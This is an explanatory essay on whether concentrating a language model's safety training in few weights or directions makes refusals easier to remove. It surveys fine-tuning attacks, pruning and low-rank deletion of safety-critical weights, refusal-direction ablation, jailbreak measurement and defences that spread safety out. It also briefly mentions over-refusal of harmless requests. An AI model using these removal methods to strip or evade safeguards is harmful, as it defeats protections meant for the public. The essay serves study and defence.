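# Does it matter that a model's safety training sits in few weights? Open weights, fine-tuning APIs and accidental loss

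## How safety is trained into a model and who can change it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A commercial model's tendency to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions comes from those same weights. Several research groups have found that this safety behaviour depends on a small share of the weights, and many of them conclude that this makes it easy to remove. How much that matters depends on who can change the weights and what they could do with the model afterwards.

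Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they train the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model learns grammar, facts and programming this way. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) point out in *Addition by Subtraction* that web text also contains toxic and dangerous material, which models can reproduce.

Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In the simplest method, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and trains the model to produce the refusals. A more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization omits the second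 model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning works much as safety training does, by adjusting the existing weights to make the answers in the new dataset more probable. The basic procedure does not protect behaviour that the new dataset leaves out.

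### Small updates

A model's weights come in large tables, or matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead leaves the original matrix W frozen and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number α only sets the scale. The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can change the matrix's output. Whoever does the training chooses r, usually far below d or k. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-1 correction to it has only 8,192 to train. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reported that the method could cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000, and that it matched or beat full fine-tuning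 on the models compared.

A rank-1 update is small in that it trains few numbers and is limited in the directions it can take, but the product of B and A generally changes every entry of W. When researchers say safety behaviour is concentrated, some mean that it depends on few weights and others that it depends on few directions.

Developers have a good reason to want safety training to be small. Training a network on something new, including safety, tends to damage its earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the resulting "alignment tax" as the model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score after.

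Safety training can sharply reduce a model's other abilities. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 4,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) paired with safe responses. Training all the weights cut the share of successful jailbreaks on one test from 18.3% to 0.05%, but it also cut the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 54.5 to 9.3. Training only a LoRA update cut the jailbreak share to 0.45% and left the exam score at 53.5. Part of the drop in exam score under full training may reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge, since the fully trained models often declined harmless instructions too. On Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, LoRA preserved mathematical ability much better than full training did, but 7.8% of jailbreaks still worked, compared with 0.05%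 after full training.

Other ways of freezing most of the network also help. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) describes a method that trains about a tenth of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words in a text to one another, and freezes the rest. This greatly reduced forgetting, whereas training the whole model on the same data lowered its MMLU score from 74.2 to 56.3.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied models trained to reason at length before answering. They found that rank-1 updates made these models about as safe as full training did, while reasoning scores stayed close to the original. Full training spread its changes over many directions, and in most layers of a 14-billion-weight model, a measure of the effective number of directions was between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture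 that most of those changes were unnecessary for safety and interfered with reasoning.

They back this with a theorem about a simplified linear model. It has two parts. A rank-r update can learn the new task only if that task needs roughly r directions or fewer. And the harm to the old ability is at most proportional to

(r − directions the new task needs) / (effective dimension of the old ability)

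so that surplus rank does little damage when the old ability is spread widely. The theorem assumes from the start that the two tasks occupy perpendicular sets of directions, which is a large part of what one would like to know about safety and reasoning in a real model. The practical test of its limits is more informative. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman gave safety training to a small model whose main ability was following instructions, LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off.

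Being able to put refusals into a model with a rank-1 correction may help developers, but if this works, anyone who has the correction can remove the refusals exactly by subtracting it. An attacker who has only the finished weights does not know the correction but might search for a small change with the opposite effect. Studies of existing models added to this concern by looking for a safety-critical region, a set of weights whose removal destroys safety behaviour while leaving general ability mostly intact. One well-known estimate is about 3% of the weights. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call the sparsity of safety a "structural weakness". They are most concerned about models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can then directly target the components that matter.

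A behaviour installed by a small change does not necessarily depend on few weights, and one spread over the whole network might still be easy to remove in some other way. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko propose a way to spread safety more widely, but their threat model (who the attacker is and what the attacker can do) excludes attackers who fine-tune, even though the most famous result on removing safety training used fine-tuning.

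### Three kinds of access

Who can try to change a model's safety training depends on how the developer releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum of release options, and three points on it matter most for safety training.

| Access | Who can read the weights | Who can change the weights | Who can watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, by any method | Nobody centrally |
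| Fine-tuning API | The provider | The provider, using data the customer chooses | The provider sees the training data, the requests and the answers |
| Chat or inference only | The provider | The provider | The provider sees the requests and the answers |

Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. They can fine-tune the weights, delete some of them or switch off any filter that came with them. They can also pass copies on, so the developer can't recall a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do the same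 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

A hosted model stays on the provider's computers. Most customers can only run inference, which means they send text and receive text. They can try jailbreaks, but these don't change the weights, and the provider can block an account or patch the model.

A fine-tuning API gives customers more access than querying a model but less than holding its weights. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on it in a private environment, and the customer gets an address for using the result but never sees the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, likens querying a model to crash-testing a car and holding its weights to inspecting every component, and places fine-tuning access in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024)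 defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and study outputs, and white-box access as full access, including the ability to read the weights and to fine-tune. Neither of these usual auditing terms fits a fine-tuning API neatly, because its customers can fine-tune the model without being able to read its weights. But the ability to change the weights may be all that someone needs to remove safety behaviour.

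### Ten examples and twenty cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models. They used the company's public fine-tuning API, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* page now lists as closing to new training jobs in January 2027. They controlled only the training data and the number of passes over it.

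Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions, from 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%.

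The damage went well beyond the subjects of the ten examples. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief by the same researchers, takes this as a sign that fine-tuning had only removed the guardrails on bad behaviour the model was already capable of. That seems right, since ten examples are too few to teach a model about malware, fraud and nine other subjects.

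Harmless data also weakened safety, though by less. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. The starting points differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. A customer could have weakened the model's safety in the same way without meaning to or noticing.

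These experiments bear on the question of concentration because nobody had to find out where safety sat in the network to remove it, and removing it took very little effort. On Llama 2, Qi and colleagues let all the weights change, and with ten examples the whole attack took five training steps.

Stanford HAI drew the policy conclusion that fine-tuning APIs bring hosted models much closer to open ones in risk. This holds up as a claim about who can change a model's behaviour, but Stanford HAI gives less weight to the last column of the table above. A provider can inspect the data, refuse the job or withdraw the resulting model, none of which is possible with a downloaded copy. In 2023 this difference was mostly theoretical, because none of Qi and colleagues' attacks set off OpenAI's checks, as far as they knew.

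### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the numbers in this field are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of declining. To compute this rate, researchers need a list of requests and a judge, which may be a person, another model or a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot help". A phrase search counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even if the response would not help anyone do harm.

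The choice of judge can decide whether a jailbreak appears to work. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models. One method translated each request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a judge rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Nguyen and colleagues examined 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They had no human grades to check the stricter judge against, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate, but it is clearly closer than 96.0%.

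The chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A method that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 90 tries about 60% of the time, and some studies report this higher figure.

The stricter judge follows a scoring scheme from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Souly and colleagues devised it after they tried to reproduce a published jailbreak and got mostly vacuous text. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer gets the average of its marks for being specific and convincing, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. The judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average. One reason was that jailbreak prompts tended to make the models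 less capable, so a model would answer, but badly.

This does not necessarily hold for changes to the weights. That comparison included Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral whose makers had trained away its safety behaviour, and it often gave high-quality harmful answers. Any claim that someone has removed a model's safety therefore needs measurements of both refusals and remaining ability.

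Even a full score on the stricter scale does not show that a model is dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing the answers would do no harm. A model that answers them all gives its user little that a search engine would not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most jailbreak studies treat refusal and safety as the same thing, which researchers increasingly question. Qi and colleagues used a better measure than a search for phrases, since they counted only the answers that GPT-4 graded as most harmful. But GPT-4 was judging whether an answer broke a usage policy, and an answer can do that without being useful to a criminal.

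The argument that concentrated safety training makes a model more dangerous depends on two claims. The first is that concentration makes safety behaviour easier to remove than it would be if training had spread it across the network. The second is that easier removal raises the risk of harm, even though ten examples and twenty cents were already enough to remove it in 2023.

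## Whether safety sits in a small part of the weights

"Safety is concentrated" can mean any of three things:

- deleting a few weights destroys it;
- it is very sensitive to changes along a few directions in weight space, a direction being a recipe for changing many weights at once in fixed proportions;
- it has a region of the network to itself, which general ability does not use.

One of these claims can be true of a network when the others are not, and which one is true matters to anyone who wants to remove or protect safety behaviour. People probably confuse them because a small, self-contained safety module would make them all true.

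### A toy model with nine weights

A hypothetical model reads three features of a request, each 0 or 1: whether it mentions poison, whether it asks about treating a patient, and whether it contains a sum. Nine weights turn these features into three signals, A, B and C.

| | Poison | Treatment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Signal B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Signal C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The model refuses when A − B is at least 3. It answers antidote questions correctly when A + B is at least 5, and it solves sums when C is at least 3. A request for help with a poisoning gives A = 4 and B = 0, so the model refuses. A question about an antidote gives A = 4 and B = 2, so the model does not refuse and answers correctly.

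Deleting the 4 makes the model stop refusing, because A − B falls to 0. The model also gets antidote questions wrong, because A + B falls to 2, but it still solves every sum. On a general exam with nine sums and one antidote question, its score drops from 100% to 90%. A researcher could fairly report that deleting one weight in nine destroyed safety and left general ability mostly intact, even though safety had no separate region in the weights. The weight that triggered refusals was also the model's only means of recognising poison.

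A small step along one direction in the weights can remove the model's safety without harming its other abilities, even when no single weight is used only for safety. Suppose we lower the 4 by 0.6 and raise the 0 beneath it by 0.6. For the poisoning request, A − B is now 2.8, so the model stops refusing. For the antidote question, A + B is still 6, so that ability is unaffected.

### Where the 3% comes from

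The estimate that safety depends on about 3% of a model's weights comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They studied the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, which had unusually thorough safety training for open-weight models.

Their method scores every weight for its importance to some behaviour. Take an example of the behaviour, such as a harmful request and the refusal that follows it. The loss L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to produce it. The score of a weight W is then

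importance = average over examples of |W × ∂L/∂W|

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Deleting a weight changes it from W to zero, so multiplying the gradient by W estimates how much the deletion would change the loss. The result is an estimate because the gradient also changes as the weight moves toward zero.

Wei and colleagues computed the scores twice. One set came from the model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions, and the other from ordinary answers in a general dataset, after they had filtered out anything related to safety. Within each row of each weight matrix, they took the weights that ranked in the top q% for safety and struck out those that also ranked in the top p% for ordinary answers:

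safety-critical weights = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

"Utility" is their word for general ability. They tried many values of p and q, and the best were around 5. (They call single weights "neurons". Most other studies use that word for a unit in the network together with its whole row or column of weights.)

The remaining weights made up less than 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on seven standard tests of reading, science and common sense stayed above 0.50, compared with 0.58 for the intact 7-billion-weight model. An attacker who also added a jailbreak suffix to the request, or manipulated how the model picks its words, needed to zero less than 1% of the weights. Accuracy then stayed above 0.53. Results were similar for the larger model.

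A low-rank version of the method looks for directions in place of single weights. Here Wei and colleagues ran the example responses through the model and recorded the inputs X that reached each weight matrix W. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of sorting a matrix into perpendicular directions by size, then finds the directions that account for most of the output WX. For refusals this gives a projection Πs, which keeps only what lies along the top safety directions. Ordinary answers give a corresponding projection Πu. The piece to delete is

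ΔW = (I − Πu) · Πs · W

Πs is applied first and keeps the part of W that writes along the safety directions. I − Πu then discards the part of that result along the utility directions. Deleting fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in a matrix, or about 2.5%, was enough to undermine the model's safety training. In one run they removed the top six safety directions while protecting the top 96 utility directions. The model then answered 71% of harmful requests in normal use and over 90% under either of the extra attacks, with accuracy still at 0.58.

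These success rates come from searching the models' answers for refusal phrases, which tends to overstate how much harmful help a model gives. The accuracy scores show that the edited models could still do ordinary tasks, but they don't measure the quality of the harmful answers.

This result depends largely on subtracting the weights that also matter for general ability. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step and deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, refusals vanished, but accuracy also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Deleting the single most important safety direction lowered accuracy to 0.38. To refuse a request, a model has to understand it and be able to write a sentence, so the weights that matter most for refusals are largely the ones that matter for everything else it does. The 3% is what remains after those shared weights are set aside, and it would be a mistake to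 conclude that most of the computation behind refusals happens there.

Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for utility in each layer, dividing the number of weights on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was large in some of the attention layers and smaller in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head. In the 7-billion-weight model, more than half of these classifiers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the best-scoring heads damaged safety less than removing the weights that ranked high for safety and not for utility. Although information about harm was available throughout the network, refusals depended on a much smaller part of it.

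*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) similarly traced most of the effect of safety training to about 5% of neurons, which overlapped heavily with the neurons that mattered for helpfulness. It also found that the top safety neurons promoted words unrelated to safety. One promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets.

Studies also disagree about where the safety-critical part is. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched off attention heads one after another and found the critical ones mostly in the middle and later layers, whereas an earlier study had placed them mainly in the early layers. When they switched off 50 of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 heads, the model began to give detailed answers to harmful requests it had previously refused.

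It is also unclear what 3% should be compared with. In a model with 7 billion weights, it is about 200 million weights. Other behaviours may be just as easy to delete. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko point to reports that particular tasks and languages also depend on small numbers of neurons. If most behaviours do, the 3% reflects how large networks store behaviours generally, and safety training is not unusually fragile in this respect.

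### Freezing the safety weights

After finding the safety-critical weights, Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing them would preserve safety during fine-tuning. It should, if fine-tuning removes safety by overwriting those weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Qi and colleagues had also used. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores during training and measured the attack success rate afterwards.

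| Harmless examples | Nothing frozen | 9.61% frozen | 19.22% frozen | 28.83% frozen | 48.05% frozen | 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The percentages of frozen weights appear to be shares of the whole model, although Wei and colleagues describe them as fractions of the safety-critical neurons. The figures match the top 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70% of the weights in the model's linear layers, which hold about 96% of all its weights. Freezing even the smallest share, 9.61%, should therefore cover nearly all of the 3% region, but it had no effect.

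The highest level stops two-thirds of the model from learning, which is far more than anyone would want to use as a defence. It cut the attack success rate from 0.53 to 0.23 after fine-tuning on ten examples, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 after fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples.

Wei and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning builds new routes through the network that bypass the frozen weights. They did not trace any such route, so this remains a conjecture, but in the toy model changing one other weight is enough. Suppose the 4 is frozen and training raises the 0 beneath it to 2. A mention of poison now raises signal B as well as signal A, so the poisoning request gives A − B = 2 and the model no longer refuses. Antidote questions still come out right. The frozen weight works exactly as before, but its output no longer determines whether the model refuses.

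Nobody could have predicted this from the importance score. The weight that opened the new route started at zero, so its score was |0 × gradient| = 0, however steep the gradient. The score estimates how much damage deleting a weight would do, so it can miss a weight that does nothing now but would have the most effect if trained.

Ease of deletion and ease of retraining are therefore measured differently. Ease of deletion depends on how much of the existing mechanism someone has to remove before refusals stop. Retraining can use any weight that is free to move, including weights that play no part in refusals yet, and its difficulty depends on how many examples and training steps it needs.

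Wei and colleagues still suspect that sparse safety should be easy to bypass, because a new route only has to get round a small mechanism. This is plausible, but their freezing test gives it no particular support. Even the heaviest freezing left more than 2 billion weights free to change, so a model whose safety depended on half of its weights might have lost it just as fast.

The toy model also shows how safety can become harder to delete without becoming harder to retrain away. Suppose four weights of 1 replace the 4, each reading its own copy of the poison feature. Deleting any one of them leaves A at 3, and the model still refuses. But raising a single zero in the row for signal B to 2 still defeats the refusal. A real network might behave differently, and some later defences have frozen weights with more success than this one, but the claim that safety is easy to retrain away because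 it is easy to delete needs its own evidence.

### Useful and harmful training share their directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in weight space that serve safety alone. Their motive was practical, because if such directions existed, a provider could fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then remove the part of the update that lay along them. The model would learn the new skill and keep its refusals.

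The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each one, they subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. They used singular value decomposition to split this difference into directions, ordered from the largest change to the smallest, and treated the top k as a candidate "safety subspace". Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they repeated the work with models they had trained only on safe responses.

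If U is the matrix whose columns are the top k directions, then P = U·Uᵀ projects onto the candidate subspace. Any later update Δ splits into PΔ, the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)Δ, the part outside it.

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. The share of the harmful update inside the subspace was no larger than that of the mathematical update, which suggests that the subspace was not specific to safety. The share grew with the number of directions in the subspace, as it also did for random subspaces.

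Any training has a strong effect along the candidate directions, though. Keeping the part of the mathematical update that lay along them made the model better at mathematics than keeping an equally large part along random directions did, and keeping the part of the harmful update along them made the model more harmful.

Ponkshe and colleagues next trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material, which is closer to what a provider might face. They removed the part of the resulting update inside the candidate subspace and kept the rest. Harmfulness fell as they removed more, but so did mathematical ability. Removing the top directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random ones did, without a greater reduction in harmfulness.

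It remained possible that safety had its own directions somewhere else. To check, they compared whole updates with one another. They took the main directions of two updates, as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns, and computed

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when one set contains the other. Alignment and harmful training push the same behaviour in opposite ways, so one would expect them to share the most. In the aligned models the largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics. In the models trained only on safe responses, it was between safety training and mathematics.

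In a last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues examined activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text, instead of weights. They compared the activations for mathematics problems and two collections of harmful prompts. The activations for the two harmful collections were not always more similar to each other than to those for the mathematics problems.

I would not put much weight on any single one of these comparisons.

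The candidate subspaces contain the largest changes that alignment made, so the study could have missed a small set of safety-specific directions among the smaller changes. Some models also had little loss of safety to explain. Harmful training raised the average harmfulness of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 5. The smallest Llama model went from 2.80 to 4.07, but it was not very safe to begin with. The study is still persuasive because the same pattern appeared across models, layers and methods of safety training.

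Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that no linear subspace captures safety in isolation. Taken literally, this contradicts Wei and colleagues, who removed a few directions from Llama 2 7B Chat and ended most of its refusals with no loss of accuracy. Ponkshe and colleagues also included Llama 2 7B among their five models, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement.

But the two groups measured different things. Wei and colleagues looked for the parts of a trained weight matrix that matter for refusals but not for ordinary answers. They excluded everything important to utility before they deleted anything, so anything left was bound to be fairly separate from it. Ponkshe and colleagues, who made no such exclusion, tested whether training that damages safety moves the weights in different directions from training that teaches something useful, and found that it does not.

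The studies agree about the most important parts of the weights. Llama 2's accuracy collapsed when Wei and colleagues deleted its top safety direction, as one would expect if the dominant directions serve both safety and general ability. Llama 2, at least, also seems to have a small remaining part that it needs to refuse requests but not to do well on standard tests. That part is useful for deleting safety but much less useful for filtering a fine-tuning update, because the update mostly runs along the shared directions.

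Filtering can still be useful despite shared directions. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a defence that shrinks the part of a LoRA update overlapping with a subspace estimated in much the same way, from the difference between an aligned model and its base. The defence substantially lowered attack success after harmful fine-tuning and kept most of the model's task gains. However, the paper calls the subspace a proxy that may be incomplete or entangled with directions unrelated to safety.

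### What happens when developers spread safety out

The claim that concentration makes safety easier to remove is causal, so testing it requires changing the concentration. A researcher could train two copies of one model so that safety depends on few weights in one and many in the other, check that both refuse equally well and are equally capable, and compare how hard it is to remove the safety from each. Several groups have done something close to this for deletion.

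The best-controlled comparison comes from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko. Their method first finds the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless versions of nearly identical prompts. It then trains the model to prefer safe responses while switching those neurons off, a few at a time, starting with the most important, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. At the end, it switches them all back on.

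They attacked the resulting models by searching for the safety neurons again and deleting them, over five rounds, and graded the answers on the stricter 0-to-1 scale of Souly and colleagues. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the attack scored 0.71 before any extra training and 0.23 after the full method. Training on the same amount of data with no neurons switched off lowered the score to 0.52, and training with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50. So the extra safety training accounts for some of the improvement, and switching off the usual safety neurons during training accounts for more.

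An attacker who knows about the defence can delete more, but increasing the rounds of deletion from five to 15 only raised the score on Gemma from 0.23 to 0.27. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko infer from the failure of the attacks that safety had spread. They did not measure how widely, because they do not trust the available methods to find every safety neuron.

*No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger effects. The researchers kept the 8,000 most important refusal neurons switched off throughout training and randomly silenced 15% of the others at each step, so that refusals could not come to depend on a new small group. On Qwen2.5-7B, this training reduced the number of unsafe answers under their strongest deletion attack from 279 to 9, out of 313 harmful requests.

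Their control makes this weaker evidence about concentration. Ordinary refusal training, without either kind of switching off, had already brought the number down to between 21 and 38, so most of the gain on this model came from additional ordinary safety training.

Xie and colleagues also tried an attack that deletes no neurons. Other researchers had found that a model's activations tend to differ along one direction when it is about to refuse, and that removing this "refusal direction" from the activations stops the refusals. Spreading safety over many neurons gave Qwen2.5-7B little protection against this attack, which worked for 299 of the 313 requests on the original model and 289 on the retrained one. The same training helped much more on a small Llama model, where it cut the number from 133 to 17. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also found large reductions, such as from 0.80 to 0.08 on Gemma.

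Conversely, a change confined to few directions can make safety depend less on a few neurons. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) spread safety over many neurons using LoRA updates of only rank 32. Every 200 training steps, they re-identified the safety neurons and trained the model to refuse without them. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of an attack that deletes safety neurons from 0.89 to 0.04, or to 0.29 when they identified the neurons only once, at the start.

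Gao and colleagues add a theorem that shows how closely these defences are tied to deletion. If a layer has s safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each one independently with probability α, the chance of exploiting at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^s. If training has taught the model to do without a share ρ of them, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − α)^((1−ρ)s). The proof that this lowers the upper limit on attack success assumes that the attacker interferes only with neurons in the original safety set, but someone who fine-tunes the model can change other neurons too.

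Spreading a behaviour out also doesn't necessarily make it redundant. If refusal needs every one of a hundred neurons, breaking any of them stops it, so it is easier to break than if it relied on a single neuron. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that existing models have a similar problem, because refusal involves several directions in the activations but removing one of them is often enough to switch it off.

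Coalson and Hong's remedy is to find a refusal direction, block it, and retrain the model until it refuses without that direction. They then repeat the process, keeping all the earlier directions blocked. The finished model has several directions that can each trigger a refusal independently. They tested these models against six kinds of jailbreak prompt, which succeeded 1.6% of the time on average.

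Huang and colleagues used a simpler method: they randomly switched off half of the attention heads while training the model on refusals. When they later removed heads from the finished model, harmful answers increased much more slowly.

These studies provide fairly good evidence that developers can make safety harder to delete. They provide much less evidence about retraining, because the attacks in their main experiments delete neurons, switch off attention heads, remove directions or use jailbreak prompts.

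The models needed for a better test may already exist. Mou and colleagues made a low-rank and a fully trained version of the same model, as did Xue and Mirzasoleiman. The remaining step is to fine-tune both versions on the same harmful examples and count how many it takes for each to stop refusing. The low-rank version would also need a check with the deletion method, because an update along few directions can still make safety depend on many weights.

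No published experiment appears to have made this comparison. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that concentration makes safety easier to remove by deleting weights, but the same claim about fine-tuning has not been tested directly.

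## When easier removal raises risk

Suppose that concentration does make safety behaviour easier to remove, by fine-tuning as well as by deleting weights. It takes a longer argument to show that the model is therefore more dangerous. For deliberate misuse, the argument needs five premises:

- somebody wants the safety behaviour gone;
- the safety behaviour is what stops them;
- no other way round it is cheaper;
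- the model underneath can help them do serious harm;
- nothing outside the model would stop them.

Each of these is false for some models and some people, and when any one is false, easier removal adds little or no risk of misuse.

A model can lose safety behaviour that nobody wanted to remove. A customer who fine-tunes a model on Alpaca wants it to follow instructions better and has no use for a model that explains money laundering. The model may still lose many of its refusals, as Qi and colleagues found. An argument about what people want and have the resources to do does not cover this kind of accident.

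An attacker gains little from removing a model's safety training if the model already answers their questions, and it may never refuse them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices access to hosted models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and set them problems relevant to biological weapons. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. These were test problems, and a model would probably refuse more often if someone announced a plan to hurt people, but a careful attacker would not announce one.

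Software security has a similar difficulty. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that using a model to look for flaws in a program is not necessarily misuse. The program's owner needs to find them too, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless for defence.

For open-weight models, the premise that attackers have no easier route is probably the one that fails most often. Qi and colleagues undid much of Llama 2's safety training by fine-tuning it on only ten examples. Someone who can do that has little to gain from finding and deleting the right 3% of the weights. An attacker can also write a jailbreak or, since few criminals need a particular model, switch to one with weaker safety training.

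The underlying model may not have very dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI placed below its "High" level for biological risk. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good in *Our position on open-weights models*. But as open-weight models improve, it gets harder to assume they lack such capabilities. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

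Safeguards outside the model may also prevent the harm. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, and the provider of a hosted model can close an account. A filter that comes with an open-weight model does not count, since users can switch it off. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, which releases open-weight models, asks separately whether the model is safe and whether "the ecosystem" is ready for it.

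### Compared with what?

The literature on open models has a name for the quantity at issue. Marginal risk is the harm that a technology adds to what people could do anyway. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
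4. Look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own two examples, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but people could now fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and share the result with others who had no special skill, and many of these models run on a phone.

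The February 2024 judgement on software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models have since become far better at finding flaws, so anyone relying on that judgement now should redo the analysis.

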